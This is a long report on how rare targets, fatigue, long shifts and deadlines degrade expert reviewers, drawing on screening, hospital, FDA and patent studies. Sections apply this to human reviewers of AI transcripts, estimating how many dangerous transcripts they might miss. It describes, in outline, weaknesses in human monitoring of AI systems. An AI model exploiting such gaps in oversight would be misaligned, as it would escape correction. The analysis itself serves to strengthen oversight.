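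Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested how rarity affects detection in an artificial version of airport baggage screening. They changed the share of images that contained a target and counted the targets people missed. The miss rate rose fourfold when that share fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes earlier experiments in which untrained people sometimes missed 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contained one. It reports miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have also found the effect in American airport security officers and in drivers looking for road hazards.

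Much of the effect of rare targets is a change of criterion, meaning that people demand more evidence before they report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-screening research, reports that hits and false alarms both fall when targets become rare. People also gather less evidence, because they decide more quickly that an image contains no target and look at fewer of the objects in it.

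Haste only partly explains why people miss rare targets, because making them answer more slowly did not help. Wolfe and colleagues tried this and six other changes. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether their answers were right increased the detection of rare targets. These bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if people had simply become more willing to report a target.

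Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 members of the public lost focus while searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, a stricter standard can't be the whole explanation, since someone whose mind is elsewhere isn't applying any standard. But the participants were not professional searchers, and even their rare targets were far more common than cancers in breast screening.

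Rare targets are even easier to miss when they are vaguely defined. *How did I miss that?* describes an experiment in which people searched for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in a broader category. When category targets were rarer than specific ones, people missed 37.5% of the category targets but only 5% of the specific ones. The difference disappeared only when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. A safety reviewer often has a similar pair of tasks, such as looking for a known way around a safeguard while watching for any other sign of deception.

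### Professional screeners at work

Laboratory findings have influenced working rules. Airport baggage screeners in the European Union take a break from viewing images every 20 to 30 minutes, and guidance for cervical screening in England called for one every 10 to 15 minutes. But there is little evidence from real workplaces. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, only four of which measured it in people doing their actual jobs.

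Two of the four studies concerned radar. A brief 1944 Royal Air Force report described a fall in detection after 30 minutes among operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft. A later study mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 operators.

The third study took place at an international airport, where software added images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. One group of screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes, while the other could work for up to an hour and decide when to take a break. Both groups found a similar share of the fake threats. Detection fell over time only when images arrived at a high rate. The study had just 22 screeners, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

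The fourth study used records from breast screening in Norway, which covered 610,104 women and 148 radiologists. Over the first 100 cases after a break, radiologists' correct detections of cancer fell by 5% and their false alarms by 19%. This suggests a small decline in detection, but the radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later, and the data left out cancers they missed.

England's breast screening programme provided a much stronger test. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), usually in batches of about 35 women, and either can recommend recalling her for further tests. A third reader or a group settles disagreements. If attention fades during a batch, two readers who work in the same order will be least attentive for the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested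 whether readers would find more cancers if one of them worked through the batch in reverse.

The trial included 1,194,147 women and 360 qualified readers at 46 screening centres. For each batch, a computer randomly assigned the two readers to see the cases in the same order or in opposite orders. Each reader knew their own order but not whether their colleague had the same one.

| Outcome, as a share of women screened | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
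|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Recall for further tests | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Disagreement between readers | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference. Before the trial, the researchers had estimated from earlier records that reversal might find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the difference in cancers found is 0.04 percentage points, so a benefit of that size is unlikely. Some readers could look up their colleague's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres whose systems prevented this.

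In the trial, first readers recommended recall for 6.4% of women at the start of a batch and 4.6% by the 40th case, but they found cancers at the same rate. However, a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and the decrement usually takes 25 to 35 minutes to develop fully in the laboratory.

In their 2024 paper, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues joined up batches that readers had examined consecutively, giving sessions of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. For most readers this meant over two hours of work. Readers still detected the same share of cancers at the end of these sessions, but the share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th, and their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The comparison of early and late cases was not randomised, but recalls declined in the same way whether readers went through a batch forwards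 or backwards, so the decline did not come from differences between the women at either end.

The readers had probably become stricter about whom they recalled, as people do in laboratory experiments, but without missing more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers start by recalling women with only faint signs of disease, so a stricter standard mainly spares healthy women further tests. Norwegian radiologists may start from a standard at which the same change makes them miss some cancers. Becoming stricter can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on how cautious reviewers were to begin with.

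These results do not show that trained professionals are immune to the decrement, since radiologists have shown something like it in the laboratory. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six experiments on reading medical images, with 8 to 22 participants each, and the 2024 paper counts it among the studies that observed a decrement. In the clinic, readers set their own pace, took breaks when they chose, and knew that a missed cancer would harm a real patient. They also had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and audit their own results.

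The kind of image may matter as much as the training. By 1971 Broadbent had concluded that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. The English results support this conclusion, but the trial did not record working hours or how tired readers felt, so it cannot show how well someone reads scans after a night without sleep.

### Ten dangerous transcripts among 10,000

Reading thousands of model transcripts to find a rare dangerous one is much like a screening reader's work. The work of network security analysts is closer in content. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes how these analysts check long lists of automated alerts one by one, most of them false. No published study has measured the miss rates of transcript readers at AI laboratories, so any estimate has to come from other occupations.

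A transcript stays on the screen, and its reader can normally decide when to move on. If the English results carry over, the rarity of what the reader is looking for is a bigger worry than a long session. But a launch date sets the pace, and the airport study found a decline when the pace was high. Someone who watches an AI agent's actions live and must stop a harmful one in time is more like a radar operator, because the signal may be gone within seconds.

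Suppose that one person reads 10,000 transcripts, 10 of which are dangerous. In the English data, screening found 8,761 cancers and another 2,046 came to light through symptoms within three years, which gives a possible miss rate of 19%. The reader would miss about two of the dangerous transcripts at that rate, and about four at the 40% rate found among untrained people searching for rare targets.

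| Miss rate | Dangerous transcripts found | Dangerous transcripts missed | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (English breast screening) | about 8 | about 2 | 12% |
| 40% (untrained people in experiments) | 6 | 4 | 0.6% |

Both rates are rough guides. Some of the later cancers were probably too small to see at screening, so 19% overstates the error rate. But two readers checked each case, and one reader alone would find fewer cancers. Dangerous transcripts in this example are also rarer than cancers in English screening or targets in the 2005 experiment, so the prevalence effect could be stronger.

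The reader will also flag harmless transcripts. Screening readers in England wrongly recalled 4.7% of healthy women early in the first session of the working day and 3.5% later in that session. At those rates, the reader would flag between 350 and 470 of the 9,990 harmless transcripts. If the reader also finds eight dangerous ones, only about one flag in 45 to 60 is correct. Whoever checks the flags would then also see few real problems, and may start dismissing flags too readily.

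The figures in the table's last column assume that each miss is independent of the others. If all ten transcripts contain the same fault, finding it in six is enough to reveal it. But a reader who doesn't recognise the fault as dangerous may miss all ten, however attentive they are. The results for vague targets suggest that this is more likely when readers are told to look for anything harmful than when they are given a description of a particular fault.

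These miss rates do not apply to the committee that decides whether to release the model, because neither the clock test nor the baggage experiments measured how well people weigh the evidence in a report.

But the committee does depend on the readers' count. If the readers find only six of the ten dangerous transcripts among 10,000, the report will give a rate of 6 in 10,000 instead of 10 in 10,000. If the committee knew that the readers miss 40% of dangerous transcripts, it could correct the count by dividing six by 0.6. Someone would first have to measure that miss rate, for example by planting test transcripts among the real ones.

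## Long shifts and patient load in hospitals

Before a major launch, safety reviewers may work longer days and have more material to review, which makes it hard to tell whether tiredness or workload harms their judgement more. Junior doctors face both pressures too, because they lose sleep on night shifts and have more patients each when a unit is short of staff. Hospital researchers have changed doctors' schedules at random and counted their errors, but no AI developer is known to have done this with its reviewers.

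### Splitting the overnight shift

Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns’ Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, studied interns (doctors in their first year of training after medical school) in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, three interns shared a unit and each worked overnight every third night. They were scheduled to work up to 34 hours in a row and 77 to 81 hours a week.

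The new schedule divided the long shift between two people. One intern worked from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m., and another worked from 9 p.m. to 1 p.m. the next day. This limited continuous work to about 16 hours and the scheduled week to 60 to 63 hours. Each intern spent three weeks on each schedule, in a different unit each time, and the researchers randomly assigned the schedules to the units. Interns slept nearly an hour more per day on the new schedule.

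Six physicians followed the interns day and night, for 5,888 hours in total, to find errors. Nurses also checked patients' charts, staff could report incidents, and a computer system searched for signs of harm. Two doctors who did not know which schedule the intern was on then independently classified each incident. They counted an error as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so. But the physicians following the interns knew the schedule, which could have influenced what they recorded.

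Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule, with its long shifts, than on the shorter schedule. The rates were 136.0 and 100.1 per 1,000 patient-days (one patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day). The gap was widest for diagnostic errors, which were 5.6 times as frequent on the traditional schedule, although there were only 27 of them in the whole trial.

Colleagues caught many of the errors before they reached a patient. The trial did not find a clear difference in harm to patients, but it was far too small to rule one out. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety*, a review of such research, warns against treating harmless errors as injuries or deaths. That distinction matters less for safety reviewers, because they are often the last people who could catch a fault before release.

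The shorter schedule also needed a fourth intern, which kept the unit's total hours from falling. Three interns working 77 to 81 hours a week provided 231 to 243 hours in total, and four working 60 to 63 provided 240 to 252.

### Shorter shifts with more patients per doctor

A larger trial produced the opposite result. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) studied residents, the American term for doctors in specialist training, in six children's intensive care units between 2013 and 2017. Each unit spent one period with shifts of 24 hours or more and another with shifts of at most 16 hours, in random order. Staff had four months to get used to each schedule before eight months of data collection. Observers watched residents for 72,102 hours.

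Residents working the shorter shifts slept 52.9 hours a week instead of 49.1, and the share of 24-hour periods in which they slept less than four hours fell from 25% to 9%. They also did better on tests of alertness, but they made serious errors more often.

| | 2004 trial, long shifts | 2004 trial, short shifts | 2020 trial, long shifts | 2020 trial, short shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours | 77–81 scheduled | 60–63 scheduled | 68.4 worked | 61.9 worked |
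| Staffing | Three interns per unit | Four interns per unit | 6.7 patients per resident | 8.8 patients per resident |
| Serious errors by these doctors, per 1,000 patient-days | 136.0 | 100.1 | 79.0 | 97.1 |

In the 2020 trial, the raw error rate was 23% higher on the short shifts. After adjusting for differences between hospitals and between periods, the researchers estimated that it was 53% higher (95% confidence interval 37% to 72%).

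The results behind this average differed widely between hospitals. The error rate rose at three of them, to between about 1.5 and 6 times the rate on long shifts. Two hospitals had no clear change, and at the sixth the error rate fell by about three-quarters.

Patient load may explain the pattern. The hospitals decided how to staff the new schedule, and the average number of patients per resident rose by nearly a third. Errors rose at the three hospitals that started with the most patients per resident and fell at the one that started with the fewest. In Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts*, Charles Czeisler, one of the investigators, said that residents at one hospital had four or five patients each before the change, while those at another had ten. He thought that 25% more patients could push a heavily loaded unit to "a breaking point".

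The researchers also adjusted statistically for patient load, but the result depended on how they modeled it. When they treated the number of patients per resident as a continuous quantity, the short shifts appeared to reduce errors by 46%. When they sorted the loads into four groups, the reduction was 26%, and with three groups the short shifts appeared to increase errors by 32%. Because the estimate changes direction with the grouping, it cannot establish how much of the harm came from workload, and Landrigan and colleagues call these findings exploratory. With only six hospitals, differences in supervision could also have contributed.

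Shorter shifts also mean that doctors hand over their patients more often, which is another possible cause. But handovers increased at all six hospitals, including the one where errors fell sharply, and in the 2004 trial, where errors also fell.

Two other large American trials, FIRST in surgery and iCOMPARE in internal medicine, found no change in deaths when hospitals limited shifts. Neither trial specified how hospitals should cover the missing hours, so some may have given residents more work and others may have hired more staff. Shorter shifts also do not always make doctors more alert. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a systematic review, describes several randomised trials in which residents on shorter shifts were no less sleepy or fatigued.

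In practice, rest helps only if the employer does not make up for it by giving each person more work. The evidence for this is good but indirect, because the 2004 trial changed hours and staffing together and the 2020 trial did not assign patient loads at random. Neither trial shows how many patients or test reports are too many for one person.

### Which abilities suffer after a long day awake

Hospital trials measure the effects of sleep loss together with those of everything else that happens on a ward. *Moderate sleep deprivation produces impairments in cognitive and motor performance* (Williamson and Feyer, 2000) reports a more controlled experiment, in which 39 transport and army employees stayed awake for 28 hours and, in a separate session, drank measured doses of alcohol. After 17 to 19 hours without sleep, between about 10:30 p.m. and 1 a.m., they did as badly on some tests as they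 did with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in Australia. On some tests they responded up to 50% more slowly.

These hours were not extreme, since someone who gets up at 6 a.m. and is still reading test results at 11 p.m. has been awake for 17 hours. Part of the decline may come from the late hour rather than the time awake, because alertness follows a daily rhythm, but both affect a reviewer who works late.

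*Development of Measures of Fatigue* (Williamson, Feyer and colleagues, 2000) describes all eight tests, including a version of Mackworth's clock. Watching the clock and reacting to simple signals were among the tasks that sleep loss impaired most. Visual search and logical reasoning showed no effect of sleep loss, although alcohol made people less accurate at both.

This suggests that a tired person can be poor at noticing things and still follow an argument. The large difference in diagnostic errors among the Boston interns can still be consistent with this, because many diagnostic errors are failures to look. One intern in that trial did not examine a patient's back and so missed a rash that indicated Lyme disease. Another went 36 hours without checking laboratory results, and a third miscalculated a patient's fluid balance by a factor of 100. None of these mistakes required faulty reasoning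 about the evidence the intern had.

A tired safety reviewer may make the same kind of error, such as approving a well-argued summary without opening the transcripts behind it. This is an inference, because a short logic test is much easier than deciding whether conflicting evaluations justify a release. Hours of such work could well expose a weakness that a few minutes of testing did not.

### Handing over unfinished work

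If reviewers work shorter days in the same busy period, they have to hand unfinished work to one another more often. In the 2004 trial, Landrigan and colleagues scheduled an hour of overlap each evening and designed a computerised template for handovers, but the interns never fully adopted the template. Night interns were often unaware of important details about patients admitted during the day.

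Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a more thorough approach called I-PASS with residents in nine hospitals. The name is a reminder of what a handover should contain:

- **I**llness severity, or how sick the patient is;
- **P**atient summary;
- **A**ction list, with the tasks still to do;
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what might go wrong and how to respond;
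- **S**ynthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

Residents also attended a workshop, practised in simulated handovers, and received feedback from senior doctors who watched them. The researchers compared the six months before the programme with the six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and injuries caused by errors fell by 30%. Handovers took almost no longer than before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

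The study did not randomly assign hospitals to the programme, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. However, the rate of injuries that doctors could not have prevented stayed about the same, which makes a general improvement in patients' health or in record-keeping a less likely explanation. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals but not at the other three, even though handovers had improved there.

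A follow-up in 32 hospitals, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, covered adult as well as children's medicine. Residents reported 47% fewer harmful events related to handovers after the programme began. Such self-reports are weaker evidence than the observations and chart reviews in the Boston trial.

The contingency plan and the repetition at the end are probably the most useful parts for safety reviewers to copy. Suppose a reviewer has spent three days on an unexplained test result and hands it to a colleague the night before a decision. The colleague needs to know which explanations the reviewer has already ruled out and what result should stop the release. If the colleague repeats this back, both of them can catch a misunderstanding in time to correct it.

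### The dispute over parole judges

Discussions of tired decision-makers often cite a study of Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the share returned to about 65% after a food break. The paper suggested that repeated decisions had worn the judges down, so they chose the easier option of leaving a prisoner's situation unchanged. Psychologists call this effect decision fatigue.

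The comparison works only if the cases at the end of a session resemble those at the start. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, learned from lawyers, prison staff and a parole judge that the order of cases was not random. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually left prisoners without a lawyer until last. Those prisoners were less likely to win parole, whatever the time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation.

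Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found another explanation without fatigue. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will hear mostly quick refusals at the end of a session. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could produce much of the decline in favourable rulings, and he concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect.

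The size of the drop is also a reason for doubt. Few influences in psychology could turn a 65% chance of success into almost none within a couple of hours, and if going without food for that long did so, people would notice it in every workplace. Later evidence has also weakened the theory behind the study. In 2016, 23 laboratories jointly repeated an experiment on whether using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task, and found an effect close to zero.

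People can change how readily they choose one option as they work through a series of cases. The English mammogram readers, for example, recalled a smaller share of women late in a long session. But they did not miss more cancers, and they may have been adjusting their standards instead of tiring. The parole study does not justify a rule that developers schedule release decisions for the morning.

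Refusing is the easiest choice for a parole board, but approving may be the easiest for a committee with a launch date already announced. Even a small drift towards approval would then make the process less safe.

### Working hours before AI launches

The most specific public account of safety staff's hours still comes from Kahn and colleagues' sources, who described teams testing GPT-4o for more than 20 hours a day. It is unclear from the account whether the same people worked all of those hours. If they did, they had less than four hours a day left for sleep and everything else, which is worse than most days on the long hospital shifts in the 2020 trial. If they worked in relays, they may have been much better rested but would have needed good handovers.

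Other reports describe long hours among AI staff in general. Wired reported in June 2025 that many OpenAI employees were working 80 hours a week, and that the company planned to close for most of a week so that they could recover. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that before its launch he worked until 11 p.m. or midnight most nights and worked most weekends. He was building the product, not reviewing its safety. These accounts make it plausible that reviewers also work long hours, but they don't show how long each reviewer worked, how much they had to read, or what they missed. OpenAI's two frameworks don't require a record of any of this.

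Limiting reviewers' hours without cutting the review would require more people or more time. Suppose the hypothetical team of six reviewers had three weeks to finish its 900-hour review, so each had to work 50 hours a week. If the developer limited everyone to 40 hours a week, it would need eight reviewers or a launch date about five days later to complete the full review.

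## Drug and patent reviews under deadlines

A drug regulator's decision resembles the decision to release an AI model more closely than a junior doctor's work on a shift does. A company submits evidence about a product it wants to sell, experts judge whether the evidence is good enough, and the company expects an answer by a certain date. Patent examiners do similar work on a smaller scale, with a fixed number of hours for each application. Drug regulators and patent offices keep records that let researchers compare hurried decisions with the rest and look for mistakes found years later.

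### The drug-review clock

In the two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Critics complained that it was too slow, and Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more staff, and in return the agency aimed to complete nine in ten reviews on time. It had 12 months for a standard drug, later cut to 10, and six months for a "priority" drug, one that significantly improves on existing treatments or treats a disease that has no satisfactory treatment.

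Missing too many deadlines could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff. But once a review was late, it could no longer count towards the FDA's goal for on-time reviews, so the FDA had less reason to hurry it. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) predicted that approvals would rise just before the deadline and fall afterwards. They tested this on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 by estimating the monthly hazard of approval, which is the chance that the FDA approves a drug in a given month of its review if it has not already done so. Each figure in the table is relative to a baseline for the same type of drug.

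| Type of review | Two months before the deadline month | Deadline month | Two months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, 6-month limit | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 12-month limit | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 10-month limit | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

Before the law, approvals did not cluster in these months. When the standard limit moved from 12 months to 10, the peak moved with it, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak. The drop in approvals after the 10-month deadline was too small to be statistically significant.

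Bunching alone does no harm. Reviewers might just have started finishing work on time instead of letting it drag on. Judging whether they also made worse decisions requires looking at what happened to the drugs afterwards.

### Safety problems after approval

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before the review deadline with drugs approved at any other time. They counted how many later left the market for safety reasons, how many needed a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label), and how many lost a dosage form, such as a tablet or an injection, because the maker stopped selling it.

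Drugs approved just before the deadline did worse on all three measures. The table gives the odds ratios from the 2008 study, as first published, and from the fuller 2012 analysis of 337 drugs. The 2012 intervals are calculated from that paper's standard errors.

| Later event | 2008 odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 2012 odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
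| New boxed warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| Dosage form discontinued | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

Odds are the number of drugs with a problem divided by the number without one. If 10 in 100 other drugs later needed a boxed warning, an odds ratio of 3.3 would mean that about 27 in 100 of the drugs approved just before the deadline did. The intervals are wide because these events are rare, and for withdrawals the interval runs from a modest increase to a very large one.

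The FDA disputed the 2008 results. Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues at the agency wrote to the journal that the data contained errors and that the association was not robust. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected their data and stood by their main finding. The 2012 paper covered a longer period and adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of existing drugs for the disease and the company's record of approvals. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also objected to that paper, in *Time Enough for Safety*.

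FDA staff later published their own analysis of more than 200 drugs. As Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Officials*, they found that how close to its review deadline a drug was approved did not predict withdrawals or boxed warnings. They concluded that reviewers might be unable to foresee such problems from pre-approval data. But only 11 drugs left the market for safety reasons and only 30 received new boxed warnings, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

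Evidence from a broader range of safety problems supports Carpenter's side. Among 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms) that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, safety events were 1.9 times as frequent for those approved near the deadline (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The effect is smaller than the odds ratios suggest, though the measures are not directly comparable.

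The most obvious alternative explanation is that reviewers finish easy files early, while difficult ones take until the deadline. Drugs approved near the deadline would then be riskier however carefully reviewers examined them. Some evidence supports this: of the 222 products, those reviewed in less than 200 days had under half the rate of safety events of the rest. Comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with all the others may therefore exaggerate the harm from haste.

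Carpenter and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, with drugs that the FDA had approved after a similar length of review before the deadlines existed. The results agreed with their main analysis, which makes it less likely that difficult files explain the whole difference. However, methods of detecting harm improved between the two periods.

Haste could cause harm even if the FDA approved the same drugs, because reviewers also decide the dose, the warnings and which patients should avoid a drug. They usually settle the label at the end of the process. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications and had to rush to finalise labels. Once it had deadlines, the agency also became less likely to consult its outside advisory committees before approving a drug. In a sample of 26 committee meetings from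 2008, members discussed the label at every meeting, and the discussion was cursory at only two. Carpenter and colleagues did not directly test whether rushed labelling caused the later problems, but it would explain why the FDA had to add warnings to so many of these drugs.

### Approvals before holidays and year-ends

Regulators also hurry before dates that have no official role in drug review. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of American approvals, about twice the average for other months, and 21% of approvals elsewhere. American approvals were 45.5% more common in the last ten days or so of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods.

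Holidays had a similar effect, but only in countries that celebrate them. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. No formal target explains these patterns. The FDA reports its approvals by a financial year that ends in September, so a rush to improve the official figures would come then. Cohen and colleagues think regulators are trying to finish pending work before a break.

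They then compared reports of adverse effects for drugs that treat the same disease and were approved in the same year. The percentages in the table follow from their regression estimates.

| Time of approval | Extra reports, United States (95% confidence interval) | Extra reports, European Union (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| December | 23% (0 to 51%) | 18% (6 to 32%) |
| Last ten days of a month | 24% (8 to 42%) | 8% (0 to 17%) |

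Doctors, patients and manufacturers submit these reports of suspected harm, and a popular drug will attract more of them simply because more people take it. In the American data, however, the pattern remained after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the size of each drug's market.

Calendar dates test the easy-files explanation better than the FDA's review clock does, because a difficult file takes longer to review but there is no obvious reason for it to be ready in December. Regulators might save difficult cases for the end of the year, so Cohen and colleagues checked whether drugs approved in December differed from the rest. The December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or biological targets, and their reviews had not been unusually long.

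Companies might instead time weak applications to reach reviewers during busy periods. To test this, the researchers used US submission dates to work out which drugs were due for a decision in December. Those drugs had no more adverse effects than others. The extra reports concerned drugs that the FDA approved in December, regardless of when they were due.

When December's share of a year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each drug approved that December had about 10% more reported adverse effects in the United States, and the European figures were similar. This is consistent with heavier workloads making reviews less careful. But the researchers had to infer workload from approvals, because they could not see how many applications were waiting or when regulators rejected the unsuccessful ones.

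### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The drug studies show what happens near a date, without measuring how much time a reviewer spent on each file. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman came closer to this in a 2017 study of the US Patent and Trademark Office, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to a specialist. Most of this work is searching earlier patents and publications, known as prior art. The patent office allots hours to each application based on the technology and the examiner's grade. Examiners get less time as they are promoted, and those at the top of the usual career ladder get roughly half as long as those near the bottom for the same kind of application.

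Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through a series of promotions instead of comparing senior examiners with junior ones, because the two groups also differ in skill and experience, and those who stay long enough to be senior may be unusual. Experience builds up gradually, but the allotted hours drop as soon as a promotion takes effect, so a sudden change in an examiner's decisions at that point is more likely to come from the lost time than from learning.

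After such promotions, examiners granted a larger share of applications. They also searched less, contributing a smaller share of the prior art cited in the patents they granted. They made fewer obviousness rejections, which take a lot of time because the examiner often has to combine several earlier documents and explain why a specialist would have combined them.

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the higher grant rate reflected errors or experienced examiners no longer rejecting good inventions. They looked at inventions whose owners had also applied for patents in Europe and Japan, where promotions in the United States don't affect examiners' decisions. The extra American patents did worse than average at these offices, which suggests that many of them should not have been granted.

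Promotion reduces the time examiners have for review, but near the top of the scale it also lets them grant patents without a supervisor's signature, which could raise the grant rate too. However, grant rates also rose after promotions lower down, which reduce the time without conferring this authority. Of the studies of drugs and patents, this one gives the strongest evidence that a shortage of time itself changes expert decisions.

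### How the default decides

American patent law entitles an applicant to a patent unless the examiner can show a reason to refuse, so granting is the default. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a disqualifying document has no basis for a rejection.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an office receives 100 applications, 60 of them sound and 40 not. It could approve each application unless the reviewer finds a fault, or refuse each one unless the reviewer can confirm that it is sound. Under either rule, if decisive evidence exists, the reviewer has a 10% chance of finding it in each hour until it is found. The chance of finding it within h hours is then 1 − 0.9^h, or 88% for 20 hours and 65% for 10.

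| Rule | Errors with 20 hours each | Errors with 10 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Approve unless the reviewer finds a fault | 5 unsound applications approved | 14 unsound applications approved |
| Refuse unless the reviewer confirms soundness | 7 sound applications refused | 21 sound applications refused |

Halving the review time roughly triples the errors under either rule, but the default determines who is harmed. Unsound approvals harm the public, while wrongful refusals harm applicants and anyone who would have benefited from their products. Under the rule that favours approval, the office would also look more productive, because its approval rate would rise from 65% to 74%.

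Drug law has the opposite default. A company must show that its drug is safe and effective, and the FDA can meet its deadline by turning an application down. A rush still produces more approvals, although reviewers who followed the legal default would refuse more applications. Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons. Politicians and journalists judge regulators by how many drugs they approve. When the FDA refuses a drug, the company, and sometimes patients, protest immediately, while harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. The FDA also approves about 60% of applications, so reviewers may come to regard approval as normal.

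These reasons are plausible, but the drug data cannot confirm them. Neither Carpenter's nor Cohen's team had the dates of rejections, and rejections may also surge before deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues note that rejecting a drug before the deadline often just returns the work to the company. The drug studies are therefore evidence that hurried approvals are less careful, but weaker evidence that haste turns rejections into approvals. The patent study supports the second claim, since the same examiners became more likely to grant patents when they had less time.

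Safety reviewers at an AI developer may face conflicting defaults. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a danger threshold unless it can rule this out, so anyone who wants lighter safeguards has to prove they are justified. But once leaders have set a launch date, as they did for GPT-4o, release becomes the default, and a reviewer who wants to stop it has to find a reason in time. If release is the default in practice, shorter reviews would lead to more mistaken releases even if the official standard stayed the same. No one has tested this at an AI developer, and the patent study applies better to reviewers who search for faults than to executives who weigh a finished report.

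### What delay costs patients

Slow reviews also harm people. The approval system is as responsible for the death of a patient waiting for an effective drug as for a death from an unsafe one, but patients who die waiting are much harder to identify. The Mercatus Center, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that strict standards also reduce the number of drugs companies develop in future. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from ITIF, another think tank, cites the rapid approval of COVID-19 vaccines as an example of what faster procedures can achieve.

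The deadlines coincided with much faster reviews. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The same law paid for extra staff, which probably helped too. If a drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year, approving it 14 months sooner saves nearly 1,200 lives, which could outweigh considerable harm from hurried decisions about other drugs.

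Cohen and colleagues made a rough estimate of that harm. American and European regulators approved an average of 77 drugs each December, and drugs approved in other months had about 1,200 reported adverse effects each. If each December drug had 20% more, that would be roughly 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6% of American reports involved a death, so the extra reports would include about 1,400 deaths a year. Other plausible assumptions raised the estimate to as many as 9,000 deaths. These estimates assume that the December rush caused the extra reports and that the drugs caused the reported deaths.

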